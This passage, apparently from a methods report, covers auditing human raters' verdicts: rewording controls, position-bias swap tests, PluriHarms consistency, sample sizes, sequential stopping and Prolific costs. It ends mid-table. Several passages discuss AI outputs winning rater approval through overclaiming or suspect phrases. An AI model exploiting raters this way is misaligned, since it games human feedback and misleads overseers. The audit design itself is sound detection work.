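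Checkers should pay particular attention to features associated with persuasion. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) related the wording of replies in online discussions to whether people changed their minds. Longer replies did better, with an odds ratio of 1.46 (the factor by which the odds of persuasion rise with the feature), as did replies with links (1.16) and replies with more definitive language (1.07). These are associations, and all three features overlap with the merits. A link is evidence, certainty is part of the strength of a claim, and longer replies often have more content, which may explain why they did better. Inclusive language, which is closer to pure style, had no reliable association with persuasion.

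How many rewordings the laboratory has to check depends on what it wants to learn. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) tested AI judges on research ideas rewritten in different styles. People evaluated a random sample of 320 pairs of originals and rewrites, and the paper reports that the rewrites mainly changed the style and preserved the scientific value. Checking a sample is reasonable when the result is an average over many ideas, although even 320 pairs without a single failure would be compatible with a failure rate of about 1%. A laboratory testing one answer about refrigerators may have only five rewordings, and it needs to check every one.

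### A sample of phrasings and two controls

A laboratory that tests one rewording learns only how raters respond to that wording. If A gains 8 points, the gain might come from the opening sentence or a single word. The laboratory should therefore test several rewordings, treat them as a sample of the many ways to put the argument, and randomly assign them to raters.

Suppose an audit uses five phrasings of answer A, including the original, and shows each to a different 200 raters, with answer B unchanged. The shares choosing A are 56%, 46%, 51%, 45% and 52%. Their standard deviation is about 4.5 points, but chance alone would produce about 3.5 with 200 raters per phrasing. Subtracting the chance variance from the observed variance (20.5 − 12.5 = 8) gives a best estimate of about 3 points for the standard deviation due to phrasing. This estimate is uncertain, because a spread at least this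 wide would appear in about one audit in six if phrasing had no effect. An auditor who had tested only the phrasings with 56% and 46% would have reported a statistically significant effect of 10 points.

The audit also needs two controls. One is the unchanged repeat, which gives the baseline flip rate. The other is a version with a deliberate change of merits that raters ought to notice. In our example, the seal could cost $600 instead of $60, so that it would take 7.5 years to recover the extra money, while the answer still recommends the repair. Raters who read carefully should choose A less often. Some possible results show why the audit needs both controls:

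| Flips, unchanged repeat | Flips, equivalent rewording | Flips, weakened argument | What the laboratory can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 19% | 45% | Raters notice the merits, and these rewordings make little difference |
| 18% | 30% | 45% | These rewordings change verdicts |
| 18% | 19% | 20% | Raters may not be reading closely, so their steadiness under rewording proves little |
| 38% | 39% | 45% | Raters are so inconsistent that the audit can detect only large effects |

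The total number of flips can hide a shift here too, so the laboratory should also count flips toward and away from the reworded answer separately. It should reword only one answer in a pair at a time. Raters may remember their earlier verdicts less often when the text has changed, so it is safest to also compare first verdicts from different raters.

Ghafouri and colleagues define a rater's framing consistency as the share of reworded items on which she gives the same verdict, and take a low value as a sign of constructed preferences. Like position consistency, this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how consistent the same rater is when items are repeated unchanged.

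### Rewording the question or the instructions

Besides rewording the output, the laboratory can reword the question it asks raters or the instructions they read before they start. Each change tests something different, and if the laboratory makes two at once, it can't tell which one affected the verdicts.

| Reworded text | Refrigerator example | How far the change reaches | What to randomise |
|---|---|---|---|
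| Output | "Recover the extra money" becomes "get back the extra money" | One answer | The version each rater sees of each item |
| Question | "Which answer is more helpful?" becomes "Which answer would help the user more?" | Every verdict given under that question | Raters, or blocks of items |
| Instructions | A new definition of "helpful" in the guidelines | Everything the rater does after reading it | Raters |

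Survey researchers have tested questions this way for decades with the split ballot, in which they randomly divide respondents and ask each half a differently worded question. Kern and colleagues cite a well-known pair of questions, one asking whether the government should forbid cigarette advertisements on television and the other whether it should allow them. Forbidding and not allowing amount to the same policy, so the share answering "yes" to the first should match the share answering "no" to the second. The shares often differ, with more people typically refusing to allow something than agreeing to forbid it. If 40% would forbid the advertisements and 55% would not allow them, the wording shifted the result by 15 points. The test measures only this overall shift, not how many individuals would change their answers, because no respondent sees both questions.

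A laboratory could run the same test by asking half its raters whether an answer is harmful and half whether it is safe. The effect will probably be larger for matters of opinion, since Kern and colleagues note that survey questions about opinions are more sensitive to wording than questions about facts. They also explain that the effect of question design is noise if there is a true label, but if both designs are equally valid, the researcher has changed the concept that the labels measure. The second possibility is serious for words such as "harmful" and "safe", because an answer can seem neither harmful nor entirely safe.

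In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to steer raters' verdicts by changing what they saw and were asked. Participants watched pairs of short routes taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid and chose one route from each pair. The vehicle gained points for collecting coins and reaching its destination, and lost a point with every move. All participants learned the scoring rules first, so the researchers knew what each route was worth.

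A rater can compare two routes by the points collected along the way (partial return) or by how far each route falls short of the best possible driving (regret). A vehicle that turns away from its destination to pick up a coin can collect more points than one on the other route and still have higher regret. The algorithm that learns from the verdicts is built on the assumption that raters use one of these standards, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted raters to follow whichever one it was. They tried displaying each route's partial return or regret on the screen, training raters to use the standard, and changing only the question.

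| Intervention | People per group | Verdicts closer to points? | Verdicts closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the figure | 39 to 43 | Yes (*p* < 0.01) | Yes (*p* < 0.01) |
| Train raters, then test on the same task | 10 | Yes (*p* < 0.01) | Yes (*p* < 0.01) |
| Train raters, then test on a new task | 10 | Yes (*p* < 0.01) | No |
| Change the question | 9 | Slightly (*p* < 0.05) | Slightly, not significant |

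In the question experiment, raters in the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In another version, random tunnels moved the vehicle around the grid, and the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to direct attention to a route's expected outcome. It didn't do so significantly, but it unintentionally moved verdicts significantly toward regret.

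These questions were meant to make raters apply different standards, so they are not equivalent rewordings. The experiment does show that a question's wording can have effects its author didn't foresee, so a laboratory that edits its question halfway through a project could mistake the effect of the edit for a change in its raters. But each group saw only one phrasing, so nobody knows whether another question about decision-making would have had the same effect. The significance tests also appear to compare individual verdicts, and with nine people per group, one or two unusual participants could account for much of a small difference.

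Testing a change to the instructions takes even more raters, because a rater can't unread a definition and each person effectively counts once. Kern and colleagues gave all five of their groups the same tutorial, with the same definitions and examples, so that only the layout differed. In PluriHarms, raters saw a question about the weather in Seattle as the example of a 0 and a request about trafficking children as the example of a 100. A milder example for 100 could well raise the scores of many prompts, even if their wording stayed the same.

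### What the PluriHarms analysis shows

The most detailed evidence on wording and human verdicts comes from Ghafouri and colleagues' analysis of PluriHarms. They used an embedding model to score how similar pairs of prompts were in meaning, with identical texts scoring 1, and kept the seven pairs that scored at least 0.70. One researcher read these pairs and judged three to be equivalent, meaning that raters should give both prompts about the same harm score. In the other four, the researcher thought one prompt should score higher, for example because it was more graphic or concerned younger children.

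| "Equivalent" pair | Raters | Mean harm, prompt A | Mean harm, prompt B | Up to 15 points apart | 16 to 30 apart | More than 30 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 100 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 89.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 90 | 48.2 | 49.3 | 63.3% | 14.4% | 22.2% |
| Overriding reactor safety systems | 91 | 79.6 | 64.7 | 58.2% | 17.6% | 24.2% |
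| All three | 281 | | | 70.8% | 12.5% | 16.7% |

One rater of the reactor pair gave the scores of 100 and 0 mentioned earlier. Ghafouri and colleagues call the large differences direct evidence of constructed preferences.

There is reason to doubt the 16.7% share of large differences, because one of the three pairs, the Goldman Sachs prompts, isn't a rewording. One prompt asks which degrees are common among senior executives, and the other asks where the current chief executive went to college and what he studied. Raters gave both low scores because both are harmless. Without this pair, the share rises to 23% (42 of 181), but only two pairs are left.

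A similarity score of 0.70 is also a weak test of equivalence, since the researcher judged four of the seven pairs that passed it not to be equivalent. The score detects a shared topic more readily than the differences that matter to an audit. Ghafouri and colleagues couldn't set a stricter limit because no pairs in PluriHarms reached 0.80.

Close matches are rare because of how the dataset was built. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 prompts, ranging from completely benign to unambiguously harmful. They then selected 150 prompts, with no more than two from the same original. If the two reactor prompts came from the same original, the model had written them to differ in harm, and the gap between their average ratings of 79.6 and 64.7 would partly be a correct response to different content.

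The 16.7% also has no baseline, since no rater saw an identical prompt twice. Ghafouri and colleagues address the related objection that raters were inattentive by noting that the inconsistencies persist among people who passed attention checks. But an attentive rater can rate the same prompt 40 one hour and 75 the next.

The averages are more informative here than the share of large differences. On the app pair they are almost equal, as they would be if the differences were noise and the upward and downward shifts roughly cancelled out. On the reactor pair the average fell by 14.9 points. Even if individual differences had a standard deviation of 30 points, random noise would move the average of 91 raters by only about 3 points, so something about the prompts must have lowered it, which could be the wording or the content. One prompt asked how to raise reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms,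 which sounds like sabotage. The other asked how to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown, which a rater might see as reckless management.

The four pairs that were supposed to differ work as a rough control for changed merits. Raters scored the more harmful prompt at least 16 points higher in only 27.0% of cases, and in 7.9% they scored the milder prompt that much higher. (Ghafouri and colleagues describe the 27.0% differently in their main text and their appendix, but the figures fit the appendix.) In three of the four pairs, the average moved in the expected direction by only 5 to 6 points. The "equivalent" reactor pair therefore differed more than most of the pairs that one researcher had judged to be different. Either wording affects scores more than real differences in harm do, or the researcher misjudged some pairs. An independent check by a second person could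 have helped settle which.

Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small survey of 15 people, who scored reworded prompts directly. Two of them (about 13%) changed a score by 15 points or more between equivalent versions. Across two pairs, the average score shifted by 17.7 points, and one of the shifts was statistically significant. These results are hard to reconcile. The reported standard deviation of 11.5 implies that one pair's averages were about 26 points apart. If only two people moved by 15 points or more, a gap that large would require both to move across nearly the whole scale and everyone else to move almost 15 points in the same direction. The survey had no unchanged repeats either. One of its examples kept the answer the same but changed the question from how much people liked it to how much they preferred it, which tests the effect of changing the question, not the output.

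### Experiments that vary how an AI argues

Several recent experiments vary how an AI presents its case to people and measure the response, but they change more than the wording. In *It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026), 98 people judged whether 40 claims were true, could ask for advice, and could then revise their answers. The advice followed one of eight rhetorical patterns, such as a direct answer, a step-by-step explanation or a series of questions. Accuracy rose most with the step-by-step explanation and the direct answer. Participants most liked a pattern that directed them to plausible but tangential context.

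This gap between what people like and what helps them would interest a laboratory, but the study's design can't show that wording caused it. Each pattern appeared with its own five claims, so a pattern could look good because its claims were easy to correct. The researchers could have avoided this by rotating the patterns across claims with a Latin square. Several patterns also changed the merits on purpose, by leaving out key information or adding absurdities. Sabouri and colleagues call the study an exploratory probe.

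*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) used a stronger design. Participants rated their attitude to a political issue from 0 to 100, read a message from an AI or talked with one, and immediately answered the same questions again. The researchers randomly assigned one of eight rhetorical strategies, so systematic differences between participants can't explain differences between strategies. But a strategy can affect which points the AI makes as well as how it phrases them, so the experiments compare different arguments.

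In *Grounded but Misleading* (2026), people rated AI explanations of why a message was risky, some of which had been restyled. The researchers counterbalanced the order and didn't tell participants which explanations were restyled. Because the number of explanations varied by style, they pooled all the restyled ones into one category. The comparison therefore can't show whether an effect holds across styles or depends on one.

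A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that reworded an AI's argument, had other people confirm that its merits were unchanged, and compared human verdicts on the new wording with verdicts on exact repeats of the original.

### Can any rewording be neutral?

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that one could call any difference in wording meaningful. A rater who finds one version of the refrigerator argument easier to follow has a reason to prefer it. A list of each version's claims would miss this difference because it leaves out how clearly they are stated. Someone who holds this view will see every changed verdict after a rewording as a reasonable response to a slightly different argument.

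For the audit, a rewording needs to match the original only in the respects raters have been asked to judge. If they are asked which argument has better support, smoother wording should not affect the verdict. But clarity is one of the merits when they are asked which answer is more helpful, so a changed verdict may be correct. The laboratory therefore has to decide beforehand whether clarity and tone count, and tell the checkers.

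After collecting all the verdicts, the laboratory can also show raters both versions and ask whether any difference between them should affect the choice. This follows Tversky and Kahneman, whose standard of equivalence is the decision maker's own judgment. If raters say no, but their verdicts shifted with the wording, the shift is an error by their own standard. Their answers are imperfect evidence, because people often can't tell what influenced them, and a difference can look trivial once someone points it out.

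The laboratory can also compare how much verdicts shift on rewordings that every checker accepted and on those that only most accepted. If verdicts shift only on the disputed rewordings, the more likely cause is a change in meaning that most checkers missed. If they shift just as much on the unanimously accepted ones, the wording itself probably affects verdicts, unless every checker missed the same change in meaning.

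A drawback of strict checking is that it discards versions that sound more certain or add detail, which are plausible ways for an AI system to win verdicts it doesn't deserve. The laboratory can keep some of these versions for a separate comparison. The unacceptable rewording above, for example, is a worse argument than the original because its claim is stronger than its evidence supports. If raters choose A more often when it includes the claim that the user would "never" get the money back, they are rewarding an overclaim, and the laboratory can conclude this without showing that the two versions are equivalent.

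## How many verdicts an audit needs and what they cost

A laboratory needs more verdicts to detect a smaller effect. It also has to decide how often it can accept being wrong. Researchers commonly use a significance level of 5%, which means a 5% chance of reporting an effect when none exists, and a power of 80%, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size. The flip rates, approval rates and correlations in the following examples are illustrative, and a laboratory would replace them with figures from a small pilot using its own raters.

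### Position bias in a pool

In a swap test, let *p*<sub>1</sub> be the share of pairs on which raters flip toward the first slot, *p*<sub>2</sub> the share on which they flip toward the second, and *d* the difference. McNemar's test then needs this many pairs:

*n* = [1.96√(*p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>) + 0.842√(*p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> − *d*²)]² / *d*²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.842 are the bell-curve values for 5% significance and 80% power. The first square root is the standard deviation of one pair's result if the slot has no effect, and the second is the standard deviation if the effect is real. For the 12% and 6% in the swap table, the formula gives 391 pairs, or 782 verdicts, so an audit of 400 pairs is only just large enough. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) uses a slightly simpler formula to compare AI models on the same questions, which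 gives 385 pairs for the same percentages.

The same bias means that raters choose the first slot in 53% of verdicts. If the laboratory gets only one verdict on each pair, it has to distinguish 53% from 50%:

*n* = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.842√(0.53 × 0.47)]² / 0.03² ≈ 2,178

| Shift when an answer moves to the first slot | Flips toward first and second slot | Verdicts, each pair judged twice | Verdicts, each pair judged once |
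|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 10.5% and 7.5% | 3,136 | 8,719 |
| 6 points | 12% and 6% | 782 | 2,178 |
| 12 points | 15% and 3% | 192 | 543 |

Detecting a shift half as large takes roughly four times as many verdicts. Having the same rater judge each pair in both orders takes fewer verdicts than collecting single verdicts, because most of the variation in single verdicts comes from differences in the answers and in raters' tastes, which largely cancel. If *f* is the total flip rate, this swap test needs about 2*f* times as many verdicts as the single-verdict design, so it needs fewer only when raters flip on less than half the pairs. It needs 36% as many when raters flip on 18% of pairs, and 64% as many at 32%, the rate ten raters showed after three days.

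The larger number of verdicts may still cost less, because a laboratory that randomises positions and records them already has these verdicts in its training data. With 160,800 comparisons, the number Wu used to train reward models, it could detect a first-slot share as low as about 50.35%, provided the verdicts were independent. Ghafouri and colleagues list the data that each consistency check requires, such as repeated items across sessions, equivalent items in different wordings and randomised order. Of these, ordinary production data includes only randomised order.

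Comparing total flips between two arms takes more verdicts. Suppose raters flip 18% of unchanged repeats and 30% of equivalent rewordings. The laboratory needs 198 pairs of verdicts in each arm, or 792 verdicts in all, to tell these rates apart. If the rewordings raise the rate only to 23%, it needs 1,023 pairs in each arm, or 4,092 verdicts. A control with weakened arguments adds another arm.

Two mistakes can leave an audit at about half the size it needs. One is to take the sample size for two separate groups from a standard calculator and then reduce it for pairing. For two models that answer 65% and 60% of questions correctly, with a correlation of 0.3 between their results, Kotawala shows that this gives 515 questions instead of the correct 1,028. Each calculation is reasonable on its own, and the error comes from combining them. The other mistake is to assume that a significant result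 proves the sample was large enough. A shift that just reaches 5% significance comes from a sample about half as large as the formula requires for a shift of that size, so a repeat with the same sample size would miss a shift of that size about half the time.

### Raters and items are both samples

These formulas assume the pairs are independent, but they aren't if 20 raters judge 20 pairs each. The laboratory wants to know about its whole rater pool, and the 20 raters are a sample of that pool, just as the pairs are a sample of all the comparisons it will judge.

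The usual correction is the design effect, 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ, where *k* is the number of pairs each rater judges and ρ is the correlation between results from the same rater. This correlation is zero if raters do not differ in their position bias. Dividing the number of pairs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent pairs that would provide the same information. When several raters judge the same pair, the correlation between their results adds a similar term. The table assumes that both correlations are 0.05.

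| How the laboratory arranges 400 swap trials | Design effect | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|
| 20 raters, who all judge the same 20 pairs | 2.9 | 138 |
| 20 raters with 20 pairs each, all different | 1.95 | 205 |
| 80 raters with 5 pairs each, all different | 1.2 | 333 |
| 400 raters with one pair each | 1 | 400 |

All four designs use 800 verdicts. Collecting more verdicts from the same raters helps only up to a point, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of raters divided by ρ. With 20 raters and ρ = 0.05, the limit is 400, so each rater would have to judge about 825 pairs to match 391 independent pairs. With 19 raters the limit is 380, so they could not match 391 independent pairs however many they judged.

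Repeated verdicts by the same rater on the same item lose even more information. Let *m* again be the average probability of choosing A, and let *F* be the baseline flip rate. The correlation between two verdicts by one rater is then 1 − *F*/(2*m*(1 − *m*)), which the laboratory can estimate from a small set of repeats. If 60% choose A and raters flip on 18% of repeats, the correlation is 1 − 0.18/0.48, or 0.625. A hundred verdicts from 50 raters asked twice then give about as precise an estimate of A's share as 62 independent verdicts, and a hundred from 20 raters asked five times give about as precise an estimate as 29.

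*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) measures how much it matters to ignore which person gave each rating. The researchers simulated two AI models from existing human ratings. One matched the human ratings as closely as a fresh sample of people would, and the other was the same but with a random 30% of its ratings altered. They then counted how many ratings it took to tell the models apart. In the DICES dataset, where the same 123 people judged the safety of 350 conversations, 5,000 ratings gave a *p*-value of 0.019 on accuracy when the simulation drew raters separately for each conversation. When it sampled people and kept all of each person's ratings together, the *p*-value rose to 0.045. With only 20% of ratings altered, the first method found a significant difference in accuracy at 25,000 ratings, while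 the second found none at any budget up to 50,000.

Their other comparison used comments that the same small groups of raters had judged in batches of 20. On four of eight measures, taking the batches into account raised the necessary budget from 500 ratings to 2,500. On the other four, the budget grew by a factor of two or two and a half. These ratios are rough because Pandita and colleagues tried only nine budgets. The ratios also come from comparisons between models, so they show how much ignoring raters' identities underestimates the ratings needed there, but not how many a swap test needs. Li and Ding apply the same principle to AI judges, treating a whole session as the independent unit when they calculate uncertainty.

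Items can be just as uneven. Kotawala grouped 12,032 exam questions into their 14 subjects and compared pairs of AI models with neighbouring ranks. For one pair, the gap came mainly from particular subjects, and accounting for this raised the number of questions needed from 432 to 13,621. An audit has a similar problem if all its pairs concern kitchen appliances but the laboratory wants to know about its raters' verdicts on medical advice.

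Published advice on whether to add items or raters per item seems contradictory. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each of *n* documents once ranked systems more stably than rating half as many documents twice. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), simulated comparisons on 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item to reach significance when models were compared by their average distance from human scores. Additional items helped more when models were compared by how often each came closer to the human scores. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) estimated that a common design, three workers judging each of 100 items, is usually too small, and recommended more workers per item.

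Much of this disagreement disappears once the laboratory specifies what it wants to estimate. If it wants to estimate a rater pool's average position bias, each new pair adds information about both the pool and items in general, while a second rater on an old pair adds information only about the pool. If it wants to assess the verdicts on one particular output, additional items don't help.

### Testing one output

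Suppose 80% of raters approve an answer that contains a suspect phrase and 50% approve it after someone removes the phrase. To avoid carryover, each rater sees only one version. With *p̄* as the average of the two approval rates, the number of raters for each form is

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.842√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))]² / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

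For a fall in approval from 80% to 50%, this gives 39 raters per form, or 78 verdicts from 78 people. The 782 verdicts needed to measure a pool's position bias would therefore test only about ten outputs. A 30-point fall is also very large. Detecting a fall from 80% to 65% would take 138 raters per form, or 276 verdicts. The bell curve is a rough approximation for groups as small as 39, and the usual correction raises that number to about 45.

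Fewer raters are enough if the laboratory only wants an average score that other raters from the pool would roughly reproduce. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) studied this in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, using 100 conversations from PRISM. They recruited 106 people in the United States and randomly assigned them to read the AI answers or hear them in a synthetic voice. Each person scored the two answers in 20 conversations from 1 to 100, then chose a favourite or declared a tie. After the researchers excluded people who failed an attention check, each audio clip had eight to ten ratings.

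Reliability, measured by the intraclass correlation (here, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers), was only 0.31 for a single rater of audio and 0.24 for a single rater of text. Averaging scores from several raters reduces the variation that comes from the raters. If *r* is the reliability of one rater, the average of *k* raters has a reliability of *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

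| Raters averaged | Audio | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Broukhim and colleagues conclude that moderate reliability (0.5 under the guideline they follow) takes three or four raters and good reliability (0.75) takes about nine. Those panels cost roughly three and nine times as much as single ratings. For text, nine raters fall just short of 0.75 and ten reach it. The estimates are uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.65 to 0.79 for the text average.

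Nine raters per form would be far too few for the test above, since they would detect a fall from 80% to 50% only about a quarter of the time. Reliability also depends on how much the answers differ, so the same nine raters would produce a much lower reliability figure if the answers were all about equally good. Nobody in the study rated the same answer twice, so the nine-rater figure can't be used to estimate the baseline flip rate.

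Raters in the study saw or heard the two answers one after the other, and the software counterbalanced which came first. In both conditions they scored the second answer slightly higher, by an estimated 2.6 points. Broukhim and colleagues point out that counterbalancing keeps this order effect from biasing the average but increases disagreement between individuals, because raters who saw opposite orders lean toward different answers.

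### Screening a thousand outputs

Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 outputs, 10 of which raters approved because of a suspect phrase. At 78 verdicts per output, the test needs 78,000 verdicts. It catches 80% of the 10, or 8, and also flags 5% of the other 990 by chance, or about 50. Only 8 of the about 58 flagged outputs are correctly flagged.

The laboratory can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence, but it then needs more verdicts per output to keep finding 8 of the 10.

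| Significance level | Verdicts per output | Exploited outputs found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 78 | 8 | 50 |
| 0.8% | 122 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.04% | 192 | 8 | 0.4 |
| 0.005% | 240 | 8 | 0.05 |

The last row uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of tests to limit the chance of any false alarm to 5%. The third row is about what the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would require if the laboratory wanted at most 5% of its flags to be wrong on average. Kotawala applies both corrections to leaderboards of AI models, where making 40 comparisons at once roughly doubles the required sample under Bonferroni.

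It is much cheaper to test every output at 5% and then retest the 58 flagged ones with new raters. The second round takes about 4,500 verdicts and leaves about 6 of the exploited outputs and 2 or 3 false alarms still flagged. The laboratory must judge the second round using only the new verdicts, because adding them to the old ones would keep the chance results that caused the false alarms.

A two-stage design saves far more if the cheaper test comes first. One rater judges each output in both forms, some time apart, and only the outputs that flip go on to the full test with 78 new raters. We assume that exploited outputs flip 60% of the time and the others 18%.

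1. The first stage takes 2 verdicts on each of 1,000 outputs, or 2,000.
2. About 6 of the 10 exploited outputs flip, as do 178 of the 990 others.
3. The full test of these 184 outputs takes about 14,400 verdicts.
4. It catches 80% of the 6 exploited outputs, or about 5, and raises about 9 false alarms.

The total is about 16,400 verdicts, compared with 78,000 for testing everything. The laboratory uses about 3,400 verdicts for each exploited output it finds, instead of 9,750, but it misses half of the exploited outputs.

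The result depends heavily on the two assumed flip rates. If one rater gives independent verdicts on an output with approval rates of 80% and 50%, the chance of a flip is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 50%. The design would then find 4 of the 10. The 18% rate applies to outputs that raters approve 90% of the time. If ordinary outputs flipped 32% of the time, about 317 would go on to the full test and the total would rise to about 27,200 verdicts.

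To miss fewer, a laboratory can run the first stage twice, with different raters, and test every output that flips at least once. At flip rates of 60% and 18%, this takes about 30,000 verdicts and finds 6 or 7 of the 10.

AI judges might help to choose which outputs need human verdicts. Broukhim and colleagues found that people agreed more on prompts where an AI model gave the two answers very different scores. A single person matched the full panel's choice on 76% to 78% of the prompts with the widest score gaps and on 49% to 52% of those with the narrowest. They suggest two raters for prompts with wide gaps and three for the rest, and estimate a saving of about 33% on the prompts with wide gaps. An audit would have to use the AI scores to find close pairs instead, since flips are most likely there, but a baseline measured only on close pairs would be too high for the pool's ordinary work.

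AI ratings can also make averages of human ratings more precise. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) treats them as additional measurements and gives a formula for how many human reviews a study still needs. Even an AI judge that predicts people's ratings only moderately well reduces that number. This works for estimating an approval rate, but testing whether a phrase sways people more than it sways the AI judge requires human verdicts on both wordings.

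### Stopping early

An audit that finds a strong effect in its first hundred pairs may not need three hundred more, but *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten tests of AI models, notes that stopping early requires a statistical rule designed for the purpose. A laboratory that keeps checking an ordinary test and stops at the first significant result will raise too many false alarms. With ten evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% when there is no real effect.

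One such rule works like a series of bets. The laboratory starts with an imaginary dollar and, before each flip, stakes a third of its money on the flip going toward the first slot. Its money grows by a third if the bet wins and shrinks by a third if it loses. Without position bias, both outcomes are equally likely, so the laboratory can't expect to make a profit. The probability that its money ever reaches 20 dollars is then at most 1 in 20, however often the laboratory checks. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a test of whether AI models can read financial charts, uses a rule of this type and emphasises that it stays valid whatever the reason for stopping, even if the study runs out of funding. To watch for bias toward either slot, the laboratory runs a second series of bets on the other slot and raises the target to 40 dollars.

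The swap table contains 48 flips toward the first slot and 24 toward the second. The laboratory would have finished with (4/3)<sup>48</sup> × (2/3)<sup>24</sup>, or about 59 dollars, which is more than the 40 it needed to detect the bias. On average it would reach 40 dollars after about 65 flips, or 360 pairs, only slightly fewer than the 391 in the fixed plan. It would need to plan for roughly 510 pairs to have an 80% chance of finishing. If the bias were twice as strong, with 15% of pairs flipping one way and 3% the other, the same bets would take only about 120 pairs on average.

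These figures assume that a third was a good stake for this bias. A method that does not guess the size of the effect in advance needs a larger sample. Kotawala found that a rule valid at every stopping point multiplied the required sample by 2.15 on the 12,032 exam questions. One pair of models with a *p*-value of 0.00006 on the ordinary test did not pass the stricter threshold. *Are We Testing Too Much?* concludes that close comparisons may need almost the full sample. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) reports that repeated checks take some computing time, but that the saving in samples often outweighs it. For human verdicts, the computing time is negligible.

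The bets also assume that flips are independent. If one rater judges 20 pairs in a row and always favours the first slot, the laboratory can predict her later flips from the first few, and could win money even when the pool has no overall bias. It should therefore place one bet per rater, on whether she flips more often toward the first slot than toward the second.

For single outputs, the laboratory can save more verdicts by stopping early on outputs that look ordinary. Stopping early in this way cannot create a false alarm, so the final threshold needs no correction. Suppose the laboratory collects 20 verdicts on each form and continues to 39 per form only if the version with the suspect phrase is at least three approvals ahead. Testing continues about 9% of the time for an ordinary output that 90% of raters approve in both forms, and about 89% of the time for an exploited output that 80%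 approve with the phrase and 50% without it. Testing 1,000 outputs then takes about 43,700 verdicts instead of 78,000, and the number of exploited outputs found falls only from 8 to about 7.6. The laboratory must know beforehand which version is suspect.

### What the verdicts cost

Broukhim and colleagues paid participants $12 an hour through Prolific, an online platform for recruiting and paying research participants. According to *What is your pricing?*, Prolific recommends paying at least $12 an hour and allows no less than $8. It adds a fee of 42.857% for companies and 33.3% for academics and non-profits. In the audio study, comparing two written answers took 79 seconds on average, including scoring each answer, so a company would pay 79/3,600 × $12 × 1.42857, or about 38 cents, per verdict. A spoken comparison took 136 seconds and would cost about 65 cents.

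The table also gives the cost of verdicts by specialists, whom Prolific recommends paying $30 to $100 an hour. These estimates assume that specialists take the same time and that the company pays the same fee.

| Audit | Verdicts | Ordinary raters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position bias of a pool, each pair judged twice | 782 | $290 | $740 to $2,450 |
| One output in two forms | 78 | $29 | $73 to $245 |
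| 1,000 outputs, two-stage design | 16,400 | $6,200 | $15,400 to $51,300 |
| 1,000 outputs, giving up early on ordinary ones | 43,700 | $16,400 | $41,100 to $137,100 |
| 1,000 outputs, full test of each | 78,000 | $29,300 | $73,400 to $244,500 |

Reading time affects these costs more than anything else. If the item is a debate transcript that takes 20 minutes to read, an ordinary rater's verdict costs $5.71, the pool audit about $4,500 and the full test of 1,000 outputs about $446,000.

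Actual bills will be somewhat higher. Prolific cites research suggesting that pay below about $12.50 an hour for short studies, or $16 an hour for half-hour ones, attracts a narrower group of participants. At $16 an hour, the pool audit costs about $390. In the audio study, 9.4% of participants in the text condition failed the attention check, and Prolific lets researchers refuse payment for that only under specific conditions. A laboratory that brings raters back for a second session pays for each session separately, and some raters do not return. If a fifth drop out, 391 complete pairs require 489 first verdicts, and the audit costs about $330 at the $12 rate.

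Unlike swapping positions, rewording requires paying people to check that the merits are unchanged. If three checkers each spend ten minutes on a rewording, at $12 an hour plus the fee, they cost about $8.60 per output. For 1,000 outputs that is $8,600, more than the cost of all the verdicts in the two-stage design.

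## Flagging single outputs or describing the rater pool

Suppose an audit finds that raters give higher scores to answers that open with their conclusion. If nearly every answer gains about the same amount, the finding describes the raters, and a report on the rater pool is a good way to record it. If a few answers gain a lot and the rest gain nothing, the average hides which ones gained, and only flags on individual outputs would identify them. To tell these cases apart, the laboratory needs several raters to judge the same outputs in several forms.

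### Splitting the variation

Say 40 raters score 100 outputs from 0 to 100. Each output has one version that opens with its conclusion and another that ends with it, and checkers have confirmed that the merits match. Twenty raters see outputs 1 to 50 in the first version and the others in the second, and the remaining twenty see the opposite. Nobody meets an output twice, which rules out carryover, and each output gets 20 scores in each form. Each score is then a sum:

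score = average + output + rater + form + (output × rater) + (output × form) + (rater × form) + remainder

The cross marks an interaction, which is what a particular combination adds beyond the separate effects of its two members. Psychologists estimate the size of each part with an analysis called a generalizability study. The variances in the table are illustrative.

| Part | Example | Variance |
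|---|---|---|
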